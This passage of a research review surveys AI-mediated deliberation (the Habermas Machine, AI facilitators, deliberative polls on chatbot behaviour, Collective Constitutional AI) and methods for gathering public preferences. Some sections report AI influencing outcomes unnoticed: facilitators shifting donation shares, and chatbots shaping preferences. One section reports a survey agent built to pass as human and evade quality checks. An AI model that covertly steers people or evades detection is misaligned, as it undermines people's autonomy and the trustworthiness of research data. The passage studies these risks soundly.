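3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A ranked voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading drafts. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote under this rule.
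5. The members rank the leading drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements in response, the members vote again, and they finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The second model is a reward model that makes a separate prediction for each person, whereas the usual kind in RLHF gives an answer one score for everybody. The members' disagreement is therefore still present when the voting rule combines their rankings. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that this simulated election contributed most to the members' approval of the statements.

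Both of the Habermas Machine's models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. They did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions, apparently because the researchers had trained them on people's rankings and ratings of group statements.

### What the machine achieved

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people from outside the groups rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative.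 Their ratings did not detectably differ on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The machine's advantage over amateur mediators was modest. A professional mediator might have done better, and the human mediators had no critique round. The critiques clearly improved the machine's statements, since members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In a further experiment with 50 groups, members ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions written without them, which suggests that they didn't prefer the revisions just because they had put more work into them.

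The researchers also asked people before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high". They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentage on one side and the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such change in every five discussions. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

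In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and agreement didn't change. Exposure to other views therefore doesn't explain the result. Human mediation might also increase agreement, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds the human mediator won.

Mediators can also help a majority override a minority. However, the first statements gave the minority view a weight of 29%, which matched its average share of a divided group, and that weight rose to 36% after the critiques. People's own opinions moved toward the majority somewhat more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

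Finally, Tessler and colleagues held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The participants discussed nine issues over three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023. Agreement within groups rose about as much as in their earlier experiments. On five issues, opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

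The asylum result shows that a rise in agreement can settle very little. Members of the small groups generally moved closer together, yet the assembly as a whole ended up split almost evenly on asylum. The question has no correct answer, so nobody can say whether 51% is a better answer than 39%. Because all the groups used the machine, it is also unclear whether opinion would have moved as much in an ordinary discussion. The assembly had no expert testimony, which is a standard part of a citizens' assembly.

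### Do people need to talk?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) credits the machine with encouraging people to consider other perspectives but points out that group members never interact directly. The developers reply that private writing stops confident speakers from dominating and lets people say what they really think. A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), accepts that groups may lose trust and empathy without direct interaction, and that this loss may make a policy everyone supports on paper harder to carry out. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

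The lack of conversation probably matters most for a group with a hidden profile, whose members must combine facts that are scattered among them. The machine could in principle combine these facts because it reads every paragraph. But it selects the statement that members are most likely to endorse, and it predicts their endorsement from what they wrote before they learned the missing facts, so it might reject a draft that would have changed everyone's mind. It also doesn't check facts, so if all five people share a false belief, the group statement may repeat it.

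*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that systems like the Habermas Machine save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. Using representatives would let many more people be represented, but each person would have less opportunity to learn from the deliberation.

### Vague statements and hidden influence

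People may also agree with a statement because it is vague. Five people who are split over the voting age might all endorse a statement that young people deserve a say in their future. The small-group results are fairly reassuring, because outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, and members' views on the specific issue also moved closer together.

In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from a large group might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people among 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results. People could inspect every stage. But each stage would again favor whatever most participants can accept, so a specific proposal could survive the first stage and disappear in the second.

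Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered toward consensus, and that doing so may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. The developers answer that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This defense is reasonable, but it makes endorsement ratings weaker evidence of agreement on the issue, since people may rate a statement highly because it describes their disagreement accurately.

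Whoever designs the mediator also gains influence over the result. The same paper cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of goal, training data and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. For example, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a developer could instruct the Habermas Machine to highlight disagreements instead of common ground. An earlier version of the system could use a rule that counted everyone equally or one that considered only the least satisfied member. If the second model is less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write nonstandard English, their simulated votes will represent them less well.

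The developers have some good replies. The voting rule is open to inspection, and members vote on the leading drafts themselves. The researchers also checked whether groups moved toward the side the machine's statements favored, and found no detectable relationship. But that check covered only about 125 discussions in the assembly, too few to rule out a modest effect. The members' vote is also a limited safeguard, because they can choose only from drafts the machine has shortlisted.

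### An AI facilitator in a live chat

A later experiment, also from Google DeepMind, found that an AI facilitator can influence a group's decision without increasing agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide a donation among three charities. After five minutes of text chat, each person proposed a division. Groups that agreed more had more influence over how the researchers divided a real $7,200 donation.

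In the main study, with 675 participants, each group had one discussion without a facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators. One facilitator mostly summarized, while the other watched for problems such as silence or premature agreement. Neither significantly increased agreement, although the study was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. Participants still preferred the discussions with AI, most often because they felt more inclusive, but participation was no more equal than without AI.

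The facilitators also changed some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. This was the largest shift in an exploratory analysis, so the typical one was probably smaller. But participants were unlikely to notice this influence, and they reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which it occurred.

These results don't refute the earlier ones. The AI facilitators joined a short live chat, whereas the Habermas Machine collects written opinions and holds votes. The groups also had a reason to agree without AI, which left less for a facilitator to add. The total donation was fixed and there was no correct way to divide it, so the experiment couldn't have shown a gain in money or accuracy. Neither follow-up repeats the original experiment, and both come from the company that built the Habermas Machine.

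The participants had also volunteered for the study. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes other research in which people, especially those skeptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. Their absence could make an assembly less representative, even if everyone who attends likes the facilitator.

### The Waves trial in Camden

Demos, a British think tank, is testing digital deliberation with local councils in a €1 million project called Waves. The first trial, in the London borough of Camden, dealt with care for adults who need support because of age, illness or disability. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes its four phases:

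| Dates | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | Over 1,200 residents | Wrote online what would matter most to them if they needed care, and reacted to other people's answers |
| November–December 2025 | 41 residents from a panel chosen to represent the borough | Heard from experts, ranked ten priorities and proposed actions |
| January–February 2026 | Over 550 residents | Commented on a summary of the findings |
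| February–March 2026 | 30 of the 41 | Discussed trade-offs and agreed on what to expect from government, the council, care workers and residents |

The AI was used much less than planned. In the open phases, residents used a survey tool called Remesh, which predicts how people would vote on one another's answers. The council ignored these predictions because the company hadn't resolved some technical questions. The panel could also use KnowMore, a chatbot that answers questions from a fixed set of trusted documents, but hardly anyone did. Some said they didn't have time or didn't find it useful.

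For part of the second phase, small groups talked without a facilitator on PSi, an audio platform that nudged people who hadn't spoken. This matters because a council can't afford a trained facilitator for every small group if thousands of people take part. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt able to contribute, though some quiet people still said very little and several participants wanted to see one another. The council concluded that the platform was "not fit for our purpose" and held the last phase entirely on Zoom.

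The platform's voting system also handled the panel's 71 proposed actions poorly. Each person discussed only some of them, in ten-minute rounds, and the council says the resulting ranking lacked rigor. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) adds that the council already did most of what the residents proposed. The residents lacked basic information about existing services. A chatbot with trusted documents might have solved this problem if people had used it.

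Working online did have benefits. In the first phase, 59% of participants had never taken part in a council decision before, and some panel members said they could join only because the sessions were online. But Camden Council credits the large turnout to outreach through local organizations and says technology alone doesn't guarantee that many people will take part. It still prefers in-person or hybrid meetings.

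The panel gave its final expectations 83% to 97% support, well above the 73% threshold it had chosen for consensus. Some of their titles, such as "Act Respectfully & With Kindness" and "Fair & Sustainable Funding", name goals that few people would oppose. Agreeing on who should pay would be a harder test. The trial also had no comparison panel without the new technology, so it can't show that the tools increased agreement. In July 2026, officials asked the council's cabinet to note the expectations and support a campaign to influence national policy, so any improvement in care would come later.

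### Letting AI design the rules

Experiments on cooperation can measure material gain directly, because people play for money. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, a 2022 study by Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examined which rule people would choose for paying out a shared fund. Four players started with unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into the fund, which grew by 60%. As in the ten-dollar game, a player could gain by contributing nothing if the fund paid everyone equally.

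Suppose one player has ten coins and the other three have two each. The poorer players contribute everything. The table shows how many coins the players end with under three human-designed rules.

| The fund pays out | Rich player gives all 10: rich / each poor | Rich player gives 5: rich / each poor |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 / 6.4 | 9.4 / 4.4 |
| By number of coins given | 16 / 3.2 | 13 / 3.2 |
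| By fraction of own coins given | 6.4 / 6.4 | 7.5 / 5.0 |

The researchers recorded people playing and trained simulated players to contribute and vote similarly. They then trained an AI to find the payout rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players. Its rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, and gave very little to anyone who kept too large a share. When new participants played under this rule and under a human-designed one, most voted for the AI's.

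The vote measures approval, not how much money the group made. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contribute returns 1.6 coins for each one, so every player has a reason to contribute everything and the group earns as much as possible. But it leaves the rich player with five times as much as each of the others. When three of the four players are poor, an AI can gain votes by favoring them at the rich player's expense. The result shows that AI can find a popular compromise between total earnings and equality, though the tension between those goals is partly a conflict of values rather than a failure that someone can repair.

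Koster and colleagues later trained an AI to increase the players' total earnings instead. The AI divided a common resource among the players, who chose how much to give back so that the resource could regrow. It was generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who had kept too much. Groups earned more under the AI than under the comparison rules. The researchers also studied the AI's behavior and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which worked about as well and was more popular.

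Kevin McKee and colleagues changed who played with whom but not the payoffs. In groups of 16, players could give up some of their own payoff to give their neighbors a larger benefit, and an AI recommended which connections to make or break. By the end, 77.7% of choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in groups with fixed connections. The AI moved uncooperative players into small neighborhoods where nearly everyone else cooperated, rather than isolating them.

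These two experiments are good evidence that AI can help people obtain a shared gain they would otherwise miss, but the AI had unusual advantages. The payoffs were known, and it could practice on simulated players. No one had to be persuaded to adopt its rules either, whereas a fishing fleet would first have to agree to let an AI set its quotas.

### Bots that act at random

Much simpler software can help if people all want the same outcome but can't find it. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment in which 4,000 people played a color game in networks. Each player chose a color and could see only their neighbors' choices. A group succeeded once no two neighbors had the same color.

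A two-color version with four people in a line shows how a group can get stuck. Suppose their colors are red, green, green, red. The two people in the middle clash, but neither gains by switching to red, because they would then clash with the neighbor on the other side. If the second person switches anyway, the colors become red, red, green, red. The first person can then switch to green, which solves the problem.

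Shirado and Christakis added three bots to some of the networks. When the bots held central positions and occasionally chose a color at random, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%. A small amount of randomness worked best. The players' interests didn't conflict and everyone could see whether the problem was solved, so the bots clearly fixed a coordination failure. But the result is only weak evidence about modern AI assistants. Li and colleagues, who also saw groups escape from unproductive ideas in a word game, point out that these bots were not realistic AI systems. An assistant that gave everyone the same sensible advice might leave the group stuck.

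### Does discussion make people more accurate?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges of debates in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to factual questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, and the questions were designed so that this belief would lead them to the wrong answer.

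| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI that argued for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate alone | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52% | 63% |
| Then discussed it in the group | 63% | 62% |

Reading a debate helped people correct their mistakes, but discussing it afterwards added no further benefit. Questioning a single AI advocate didn't help. The improvement for people who read alone was statistically significant, but 58% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing.

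This doesn't mean that discussion is useless in general. The groups had only two to four members, who talked for three to ten minutes. They had all read the same debate beforehand, so they had little to tell one another, unlike the members of a group with a hidden profile.

The researchers also calculated how often groups would have been right if they had voted without discussion. After the debate, a simple majority would have been right 63% of the time, and a vote weighted by people's confidence 65%. Individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. Voting probably added little because people who read the same misleading argument are likely to make the same mistake.

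The experiment with AI judges suggests that aiming for agreement can reduce accuracy. The researchers told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief and others a false one, then had them discuss the debates in panels of three. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Even when they didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it 18% of the time.

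People may be harder to sway than models that hold a belief only because they were instructed to. But a mediator could have the same effect on people, and this would look like a success in an experiment that measured only agreement. Variety helped the AI judges. When panels of seven were drawn from different models and did not have to agree, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

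## Surveys and deliberative polls on what people want from AI

A developer who wants a model to follow the public's preferences first has to find out what those preferences are. This is simple only if people hold fairly stable views on how AI should behave. If their answers change with the wording of a question, or after a weekend of discussion, the developer has to choose which answers to aggregate.

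### Agreement about accuracy, disagreement about values

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compared what people say they want from a language model with what they choose. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone had to speak English, and the whole group was whiter, more Western and more educated than the world population.

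Participants first rated how important various qualities were in a model, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with little disagreement. Value alignment averaged only 54, and its ratings varied widely.

After the survey, participants held up to six conversations with AI models, some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers. The qualities people had called important in the survey only weakly predicted the reasons they gave for their choices. The design of the task may explain part of this mismatch, but the mismatch means that a model trained on people's written principles could behave differently from one trained on the same people's ratings.

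No model suited most people. In the American sample, people chose even the most popular model over three others only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The ranking matters little today because the models are obsolete and had to answer in 50 words or fewer. The disagreement is harder to dismiss, because people disagreed even when they asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

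Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. Groups of ten picked an unpopular model more often than groups of 100 did. The population as a whole rated the models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans slightly higher than those chosen by representative groups, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white groups. But their choices left non-white participants worse off.

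### Asking the whole world

The Collective Intelligence Project, which proposed alignment assemblies, now runs a regular survey called Global Dialogues. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. For each round, the project selects about 1,000 people so that different groups get their share of the sample. Participants answer fixed questions and can also endorse other people's explanations.

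One round asked 1,033 people about handing decisions to AI. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately than humans, and 65.8% said the same about deciding the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation, that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. However, 77.2% thought they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if AI gave them a personalized report on what it would mean for their household. Many people apparently want AI's help with group decisions but don't want it to make them.

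These global figures are more reliable than comparisons between countries. With 1,000 people spread over 70 countries, the average country has about 14 participants, and a result of 50% from 14 people has a margin of error of about 26 points.

Larger national samples show deep divisions. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), from the public-relations firm of that name, asked people in five countries whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI:

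| | Embrace | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| China | 54% | 10% |
| Brazil | 35% | 24% |
| UK | 18% | 46% |
| US | 17% | 49% |
| Germany | 16% | 42% |

The question is about the spread of AI rather than how a model should behave, but it shows that a global preference can depend on how countries are weighted. Survey data can't determine which weighting is right. Counting China and the United States equally gives 36% who embrace AI and 30% who reject it, while weighting them by population gives about 47% and 18%.

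### How a deliberative poll works

Most people have never had a reason to think about whether a chatbot should remember their conversations, so a survey may record an opinion they formed seconds earlier. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes how a deliberative poll works. Organizers survey a random sample of the population and give participants balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. The better polls also have a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating, which lets researchers subtract changes that would have happened anyway. Participants don't have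 to agree on anything, unlike users of the Habermas Machine, who vote on a joint statement.

Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll about its own products, according to Democracy Technologies. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, on a poll about how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. Each country's participants deliberated separately over a weekend. Software ran the video discussions, managing the speaker queue and prompting people who hadn't spoken.

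### What deliberation changed

One of the largest changes was on whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. The last column gives the change in the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the change in the control group.

| | Favor / oppose before | Favor / oppose after | Change beyond control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% / 43% | 30% / 57% | −1.15 |
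| Germany | 34% / 49% | 25% / 62% | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 45% / 36% | 38% / 47% | −0.49 |
| US | 44% / 36% | 34% / 52% | −0.60 |

Participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States also became more supportive of using past conversations if the user knows about it and can delete them. The increase was largest in Spain, at 0.99 points beyond the control group. In Germany, the largest change was a 1.01-point rise in support for drawing information mainly from organizations in the user's own country.

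Most opinions moved much less. Of the 144 comparisons with control groups, covering 36 proposals in each of four countries, only 30 were statistically significant, and about seven would be significant by chance alone. Only four of the 30 were in the United States. Support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, as opposed to romance, was between 68% and 78% in every country before the discussions and between 73% and 78% afterwards. Americans remained divided on whether chatbots should seem human. Support rose only from 39% to 43%, and opposition stayed at 39%.

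Deliberation sometimes moved public opinion in opposite directions in different countries. One proposal would let people use AI in their relationships with others without telling the other person. Relative to the control groups, Brazilians became less favorable to it and Germans became more favorable.

Without the control groups, some changes in opinion could have been mistaken for effects of deliberation. German participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell by 0.69 points, but support in the German control group also fell by about 0.5 points, and the difference between the two groups wasn't significant.

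Some of the changes came from people who had no preference to aggregate before the discussions and formed one during them. Over the weekend, the share of Germans who wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is rose from 59% to 70%, while the share who didn't know fell from 18% to 9% and opposition stayed at 12%.

Later polls have covered AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in the third Meta forum, in October 2024, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them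 for medical and financial ones, but less so if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language.

The demand for disclosure and user control therefore appears across countries, years and kinds of AI, which makes it the best candidate in this evidence for a stable public preference. Opinions are much more divided on how human, funny or offensive a chatbot should be.

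### Which answers should count?

Suppose a developer lets the larger side decide whether a chatbot may use past conversations without telling people. The developer would allow this based on the Americans' first answers but forbid it based on their later ones. A different rule for combining votes wouldn't remove this conflict, because the votes changed.

There is a good case for using the answers participants gave after deliberating. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. Someone who has learned that chatbots invent facts can better judge which sources they should use. But the public that will live with the chatbot hasn't spent a weekend with experts, and might object to rules it would have accepted after doing so. The organizers also choose the proposals and the arguments in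 the briefing, although an outside committee vetted the materials here.

Informed answers seem most valuable when a question depends on how the technology works. They have less of an advantage on matters of taste, such as how edgy a joke-telling chatbot should be. A developer could publish both sets of answers so outsiders can see which set the model follows.

### What a survey has to get right

Chang and colleagues say that their results generalize to the whole population of each country, which is too strong. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its volunteer panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in the event. YouGov invited 3,974 of these and put the rest in the control group. Only 1,545 of those invited took part, about 9% of everyone interviewed. Weighting corrected the samples for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but not for interest in AI.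 Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot. Non-users were generally more cautious about the proposals, so a sample with too many users makes the public look more permissive than it is.

Participants can also drop out. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in a deliberative poll's treatment and control groups completed the final survey. If people who disliked the discussion were more likely to leave, the final answers would overstate how well it went.

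Wording can affect survey results as much as sampling does. In Global Dialogues, nearly one person in five considered it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, according to the project's research director, Zarinah Agnew. In the Meta forum, about 37% of participants in each country thought that informed users should be able to have one. The samples differ, but people can also disapprove of something and still want it to be allowed. A developer deciding whether to block romantic conversations needs to know whether people want them to be allowed.

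A question can also mean different things in different places. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho point out that awareness and use of AI vary so much that wording that is clear in one country may confuse people in another.

A survey should record how strongly people feel, which a choice between two answers doesn't. Scales help, but their averages can make a divided public look indifferent. After deliberation, Americans gave humanlike chatbots an average of 4.9 out of 10, but only 12% were in the middle, and most of the rest were on one side or the other. One person's 8 may also express the same feeling as another's 6.

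Finally, surveys of users leave out many of the people AI affects. Someone who receives a love letter written by a chatbot may never have used a chatbot. In the Meta forum, a majority in every country opposed secret AI help of this kind, perhaps because participants could imagine being the recipient. Surveys can reach more of the people who are usually left out by translating their questions and covering many countries. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* used 36 languages in 21 countries, which hold 63% of the world's population. Even a perfect survey of living adults would leave out young children and future generations.

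### When chatbots change what people want

People's preferences about AI may also depend on the AI they have been using. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with 4,088 Americans, who each discussed policy proposals with one of six models for about ten minutes. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. Some were about taxes, energy or voting, and the others, from the Meta forum, were about how chatbots should behave. A control group talked to the same models about travel.

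About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions on the proposals moved in directions similar to those in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the issue itself seems to have caused the shift.

However, the AI conversations did not detectably change the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls. One possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll meet their political opponents, while a chatbot only describes them. Hewitt and colleagues also warn developers against training models to match the polls' results, since a model could move opinions in the same direction by worse means.

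The six models had very similar effects on people's views, so comparing users of one model with users of another might not reveal the models' influence. When a company surveys people who have used its assistant for a year, their answers partly reflect the assistant's effect on what they want.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. They cite research showing that people's preferences change with age, hunger, the framing of a question, and whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. They think alignment should mean governing how AI changes people's preferences, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. This is a reasonable goal, but preferences would still be hard to measure, since a persuasive system might also influence what people endorse on reflection. A survey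 comparing people randomly given access to an assistant with people without it would at least show how much the assistant had changed their views.

### Chatbots that pass as people

All of these methods depend on the respondents being human. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to complete surveys by itself. In 6,000 trials, the agent passed 99.8% of quality checks, which included logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines.

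A few fake respondents matter most when opinion is closely divided. If 48% of real people support a proposal, and 5% of the respondents are bots that all support it, the survey will show 50.6% in favor. The same share of bots could hardly have changed the finding that most people, 70.6%, never want AI to set a criminal sentence.

Westwood's experiment tested what an agent can do but didn't measure how many are taking surveys. A later study used a detection tool from Prolific, the company that recruited the participants for PRISM. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The flagged answers there probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were poor, while chatbots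 that took the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures.

Prolific funded the study and sells access to survey participants, so it has an interest in the result. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. In the company's own test, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from four well-known products and one agent that Prolific built, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch an agent whose maker is trying to avoid detection.

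In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood conflates several problems. A person may use a chatbot to help write an answer, or give an agent a link to one survey. It is much harder for an agent to join a survey panel on its own, build up a credible history and take part repeatedly without the company noticing. They say Westwood demonstrated only the single-survey case. Their distinction is sound, although one of the five works for the survey panel company Prolific and another used to advise it.

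Human fraud currently looks like a larger problem than bots in online surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found groups of people trading survey accounts and advice on how to get paid for surveys they weren't eligible to take. Many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English. This evidence could soon be out of date, because an AI agent that passes nearly every check makes the same fraud easier. Deliberative polls are probably harder to infiltrate than questionnaires, since participants spend a weekend talking on video.

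### Simulated respondents

Some researchers and companies would use AI respondents on purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes startups such as Simile and Aaru that build "digital twins", simulations of particular people or whole populations. These simulations could stand in for the large majority of people who never take part in a deliberation.

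The best-known test of accuracy is a 2024 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as each person would. The simulations matched about 69% of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing those answers.

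That is impressive, but it took a two-hour interview with each person. Simulations based on just a few facts, such as age and education, tend to make people too alike, as happened with Dong and Yakura's simulated writers. In a survey, the same bias would underrepresent unusual opinions, including those of minorities whom a developer might already be overlooking.

Simulations are also least trustworthy where developers most need new information. A twin built from an old interview doesn't draw on any experience of AI agents or on the arguments people hear at a deliberative poll. The person it represents has no further say in how it represents them. Researchers could still use twins to find confusing questions before a survey begins, then ask people the corrected versions.

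## Attempts to train models on public input

A few projects have asked people what they want from AI and turned the answers into a model constitution or into changes to a developer's existing rules. The researchers had to make many choices, including whom to invite and how to word the final rules, and the company that built the model kept control over what to do with the result.

### Collecting statements with Polis

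In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly a thousand Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles from the public.

They used Polis, an online tool in which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Taiwanese volunteers and officials had earlier used it to look for common ground on regulating Uber. Participants can't reply to a statement, which prevents anyone from dominating the discussion but also means that people don't have to answer objections.

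The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it. They screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that spring, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

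Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 examples of useful statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they couldn't put into effect through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.

Polis next looks for groups of people who vote alike. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, then finds the two combinations of statements on which people differ most. These become the axes of a map. Each person gets a position on the map, and a clustering method groups people who are close together. In this case it found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

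The researchers ranked statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the agreement rates of the groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

Here $P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$ is the estimated chance that a member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. In this invented example, the larger group has 65% of the participants:

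| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 99% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but only statement 2 is included. Like the bridging formula in Community Notes, the rule favors agreement between groups that usually disagree.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The larger group couldn't pass a statement on its own, because at least 72% of the smaller group also had to agree. But the objection is right about minorities that don't form a group of their own. If one participant in ten had a disability and these people were spread evenly across both groups, a statement that all of them opposed and everyone else supported would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass easily.

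Chance also affected which statements near the cutoff were included. Statements received about 140 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### From statements to a constitution

The researchers broke the surviving statements into separate ideas and kept the 95 highest-scoring ones. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's existing constitution, so that the unchanged training method would work equally well with both documents. Keeping 50 or 150 ideas would have produced a different public constitution.

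Next they merged statements that expressed the same idea and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They needed instructions because in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's training method, a language model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices then train a reward model, much as human comparisons do in RLHF.

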